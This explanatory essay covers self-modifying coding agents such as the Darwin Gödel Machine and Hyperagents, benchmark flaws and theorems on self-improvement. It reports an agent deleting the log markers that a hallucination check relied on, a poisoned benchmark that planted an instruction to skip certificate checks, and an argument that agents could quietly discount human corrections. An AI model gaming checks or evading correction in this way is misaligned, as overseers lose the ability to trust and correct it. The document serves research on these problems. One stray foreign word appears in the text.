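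It starts with a single coding agent, a Python program that sends requests to a large language model and lets the model run commands and edit files. The model itself never changes. The system then repeats the following steps 80 times:

1. It picks a parent from an archive of agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring.
2. The parent studies the logs of its own attempts at the coding problems and proposes a new feature for itself.
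3. It writes that feature into a copy of its own code, which becomes its child.
4. The child attempts ten problems. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more, and the strongest agents may go on to a larger set.
5. Every child that can still edit code joins the archive, even if it scored worse than its parent.

Because of the last step, the system never has to decide whether a particular change was an improvement. Two ancestors of its best agent scored below their parents, so a rule that rejected every drop in score would have ended that lineage before it produced the best agent.

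The система's share of solved problems rose from 20 to 50 per cent on SWE-bench, a benchmark made from real problems in open-source Python projects, and from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. Zhang and colleagues also ran two restricted versions, and both did worse than the full system. When the original agent wrote all the changes, progress soon tapered off. When the system kept only its latest working version, one bad change made later improvements harder.

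The gains also carried over to language models that the system hadn't used during its search. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original agent solved 19 per cent of the SWE-bench problems and the best evolved agent solved 59.5 per cent. The evolved agent could view part of a file instead of all of it, replace a single passage instead of the whole file, and make several attempts at a problem before using a model to choose the best. These changes are better tools in Beckstead's sense, like the forecaster's faster software.

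SWE-bench scores are less reliable than they seemed in 2025. Zhang and colleagues used SWE-bench Verified, a subset that people had checked to make sure the problems were solvable. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems in this subset that models often failed to solve, and found that at least 59.4 per cent of those 138 had tests that reject correct solutions. According to The Decoder's report, *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, the company also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training.

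Memorised answers can't easily explain why the evolved agent reportedly did so much better than the original, because both used the same language model. But a faulty test does more harm in a self-modifying system than in an ordinary comparison, because the system will favour any change that passes the test.

The Darwin Gödel Machine also found a way around one of its checks. Zhang and colleagues tried using it to reduce hallucination, in this case a model's claims to have used tools that it had never run. The check relied on markers in the agent's log. One agent removed the markers, despite an instruction to leave them alone. The check then had nothing to detect, so the agent's score rose and the change counted as an improvement by the system's own standard.

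The design also assumes that an agent with a higher coding score will be better at modifying itself, since self-modification is a coding task. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement*, a 2026 paper, describes a later system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, whose designers found that a higher benchmark score does not always mean greater potential for self-improvement. They therefore judge an agent by how well its descendants do. They proved that, under certain assumptions, a system with access to the true value of this measure could simulate a Gödel machine. A real system can only estimate it from the descendants it has tested.

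### Letting the improver change

The agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine can't edit the step that tells them what to improve. In that step, a language model follows a prompt, written by the researchers, to study an agent's logs and propose one change that would make it a better programmer. An agent that got better at a different task, such as writing poetry, wouldn't necessarily get better at editing its own code. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) therefore combines the part that does the task and the part that proposes changes into one program, which can edit both. The part that proposes changes starts with only a one-line instruction to modify any part of the code.

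They tested the system on two tasks outside coding. In the first, it predicted whether conferences had accepted or rejected AI papers, and its score was the share it got right. In the second, it wrote the reward functions used to train a simulated four-legged robot. During the search the robot had to walk forward, but in the final test it had to raise its body as high as possible. The table gives median test scores from five runs.

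| System | Paper review | Robot training |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0 | 0.060 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 0 | 0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine with a prompt rewritten for these tasks | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents with the original modifying part throughout | 0 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents without an archive | 0 | 0.116 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |

The full system beat the version that kept its original modifying part, which suggests that it became better at making changes. Its lead over the Darwin Gödel Machine with a rewritten prompt could be chance. The zeros for paper review also exaggerate the progress. The starting agent scored 0 because it gave answers in the wrong format, while guessing by coin toss would have scored about 0.5.

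To test the modifying part more directly, Zhang and colleagues took agents that had evolved on paper review and robot training, froze their modifying parts, and gave them 50 rounds to produce a good grader of solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. They typically scored 0.630, while the original modifying part typically scored 0 in the same number of rounds. Transferring only the evolved modifying part gave 0.620, but transferring only the part that did the earlier tasks gave 0.100. So the system had learned something about making improvements that was useful on a new subject.

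That advantage may not last. When the modifying part could keep changing for 200 rounds, agents that started from scratch reached 0.610, and those that started from the evolved agents reached 0.640. This difference could also be due to chance, so the earlier evolution may have given the system a head start without raising the level it eventually reaches.

Some of what the modifying part learned looks like the start of a theory of evaluation. In one run, it wrote code to record scores across generations and kept notes on why they rose or fell. In these notes, it described one paper reviewer as 63 per cent accurate but "too harsh", because the reviewer accepted only 25 per cent of papers. It rated another as having the best balance, although that reviewer was only 61 per cent accurate. The agent had begun to consider something besides its score. But the surrounding system still chose parents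 by their scores, so this consideration could affect which agents survived only by leading to higher scores later.

The agents in the main experiments couldn't change the tests, the problems, the language model, the number of rounds or the rule for choosing parents. The researchers set that rule, and so decided how much the system should favour untried agents over proven ones. The rule gives an agent a weight of s / (1 + n), where n is its number of working offspring and s is a number between 0 and 1 that rises with its score. An agent that matches the average of the best three has s = 0.5, so with four offspring its weight is 0.1. An agent that scores 0.2 lower but has no offspring has a weight of about 0.12, so it is slightly more likely to become a parent.

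Keeping the tests out of the agents' reach doesn't guarantee that the tests reward the right thing. Pu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models*, describe an experiment in which Roesner and Kohno planted bad problems in a benchmark for hyperagents. The problems involved websites whose security certificates no independent authority had vouched for. The modifying part responded by adding a permanent instruction to skip certificate checks, which protect users from impostor sites. Later agents inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for harmless problems, even after further evolution on a clean benchmark. Presumably the instruction survived because the clean benchmark didn't penalise it.

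### What the theorems assume

Mathematical work on self-modifying agents gives firmer guarantees, but each guarantee depends on something that the agent doesn't choose. In 2016 Tom Everitt and colleagues asked when an agent would want to keep its goals. An agent that judges future outcomes by the goals it will have at that time should give itself goals that are easy to meet. An agent that overlooks the effects of rewriting itself may change its goals by accident. But an agent that foresees those effects and judges them by its present goals has no reason to change them, just as Gandhi would have no reason to take a pill that made him want to kill. This result assumes that the agent always chooses the best available action and that the world doesn't reward or punish the rewriting itself, so it doesn't cover an agent that is bribed to change its goals.

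Jakub Tětek and colleagues later showed that the assumption of perfect choice matters. Suppose an agent values each step at 0.9 times the step before and sometimes makes mistakes that cost it up to one unit of utility by its present estimate. A loss of ten units 22 steps from now counts for just under one unit today, so the agent might accept a rewrite of itself that leads to that loss. The rewrite takes away a later choice in which the agent would have avoided so large a mistake. Tětek and colleagues found that losses from such rewrites can grow exponentially over time. They found no such growth when the agent chose perfectly but had a slightly wrong goal, model of the world or discount rate.

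A rewrite can also make an agent worse at learning. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2026) discusses a 2025 result on when a self-modifying agent keeps the usual guarantees that it will learn, whatever the source of its data. It keeps them only if there is a fixed limit on the capacity of all the models that its rewriting could lead to. Capacity here is roughly the variety of patterns the models can fit.

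For example, suppose the forecaster responds to every miss by adding an exception for days exactly like that one. Her revised method always fits the past perfectly, but it could have fitted any past equally well, so that fit is little evidence that it will predict tomorrow's weather. If she judges each revision by how well it fits the record, she will approve them all. She then has no assurance from the theorem that she will learn from enough data, though tomorrow's weather may still happen to suit her method.

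Wang and colleagues think this could make an agent hard to correct. They imagine an agent that learns from both task rewards and human corrections, and gradually gives the corrections less weight because they interfere with earning rewards. It might still perform well and appear to accept advice, even though the advice barely changed it. They support the argument with a small synthetic study and don't claim to have confirmed it in deployed systems.

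For systems like the Darwin Gödel Machine, *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives conditions under which a rewrite that passes its tests is very likely to be an improvement. A harness is everything around the language model, such as its prompts, tools and code. Suppose an agent fails 40 per cent of its tasks. A new version does better on those tasks, which adds 0.10 to the overall average score, and its scores on the other 60 per cent change by 0.05 on average, in either direction. Even if all those changes are losses, the overall score rises by 0.10 − 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.07.

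Such guaranteed gains add up over a series of rewrites if the method allows for sampling error and uses fresh data after each rewrite. The method stops working near a perfect score. An agent that succeeds on 96 per cent of tasks can gain at most 0.04, but the allowance for losses on the tasks it already succeeds on would be 0.96 × 0.05 = 0.048. For such cases, Cai and colleagues offer another test, which estimates a new version's actual losses instead of assuming the worst.

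They also proved that measurements of a first rewrite can't guarantee that any later rewrite will help. For example, suppose two systems face the same four equally common tasks, and each solves one task at the start and two after its first rewrite. They use the same language model, propose the same change and pass the same tests, and nothing researchers could measure at the first step distinguishes them. Yet the next rewrite lets one system solve a third task, while no later rewrite makes any difference to the other. The proof places no restrictions on how the code behaves at later stages, so researchers who knew more about how one stage constrains the next might be able to predict further progress. But even the good results with the transferred hyperagents don't guarantee that their next changes will help.

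The mixing theorem didn't cover cases like the diver's, where forecasts affect outcomes. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Regret for Reflective Agents with Lean-Verified Guarantees*, compare complete procedures, each acting in the world and building up its own history. They study agents that keep the same language model but save lessons and reusable policies from earlier tasks. Under their conditions, such an agent's long-run average loss is no worse than that of the best procedure in a class specified in advance.

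One condition is that the agent must run its policies for longer and longer stretches. If the world can take time to adjust after each switch, the agent may lose up to h each time. With stretches of b tasks, switching alone then adds about h/b per task to the theorem's limit, which shrinks to zero only if the stretches keep getting longer. Li and colleagues checked all thirteen of their numbered results in Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs, so a mistake in the derivations is very unlikely. Lean can't check whether a real language model meets the conditions, or whether the fixed scoring rule measures what anyone cares about.

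### When models rate their own work

In September 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published an index of how much of its AI research Claude leads. In its post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company put the share at under 1 per cent in February and 26 per cent in August, with people still supervising the work. Anthropic noted that it had used its own models to make the ratings.

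This resembles *Consumer Reports* ranking itself, although the models rated how much of the work Claude led, not whether Claude's standards were the best. If the same model rated the work from both months, a constant tendency to exaggerate Claude's part wouldn't easily explain such a large rise. If newer models rated the later work, the rating method may have changed along with the work. Lipton's advice about track records applies here. Ratings from people who worked on the projects would be a check independent of Claude's judgment. Even accurate ratings would show only who led the research, and a model could lead a great deal of research without improving the standards used to judge it.

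The risk is greater when a system can change how it scores itself. Pu and colleagues point out that higher scores may then reflect a change in what the system measures. They cite work in which a system's answers became less correct by an outside measure while the scores it used to accept updates rose. To test whether a new way of making improvements is better, they recommend running it alongside the old one with an equal budget. Someone outside the system still has to decide how to compare the results.

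### Who sets the standards?

A Gödel machine's fundamental standards are its current axioms and utility function. Its designers write the original ones. The machine can replace its standards, but it uses the current ones to decide whether to do so.

In the Darwin Gödel Machine and the main hyperagent experiments, the researchers set the fundamental standards, which are the tests and the rule for choosing parents. The language model also affects which changes the agents propose, but bad proposals usually produce offspring with low scores. The hyperagents improved their method of finding changes that raise those scores. This method is a more impressive tool than a better file editor, but it is not one of the fundamental standards.

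Zhang and colleagues also report preliminary experiments in which the agents could alter the rule for choosing parents. If researchers judge the new rule by whether it raises test scores, the rule too is a tool, and the tests remain the fundamental standard. To show that a system had improved its fundamental standards, researchers would have to let it change the tests and then judge the result by an independent measure, which none of these experiments did. A success would show that the new standards were better by the researchers' measure, but the system itself might have had no reason to expect that.

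OpenAI's auditors found that SWE-bench Verified, one of these standards, was rejecting correct solutions. They could see this because they cared whether the solutions worked and used the benchmark only to find out. The Darwin Gödel Machine had no standard beyond the benchmark score, so it counted a correct solution that failed the tests as a failure.
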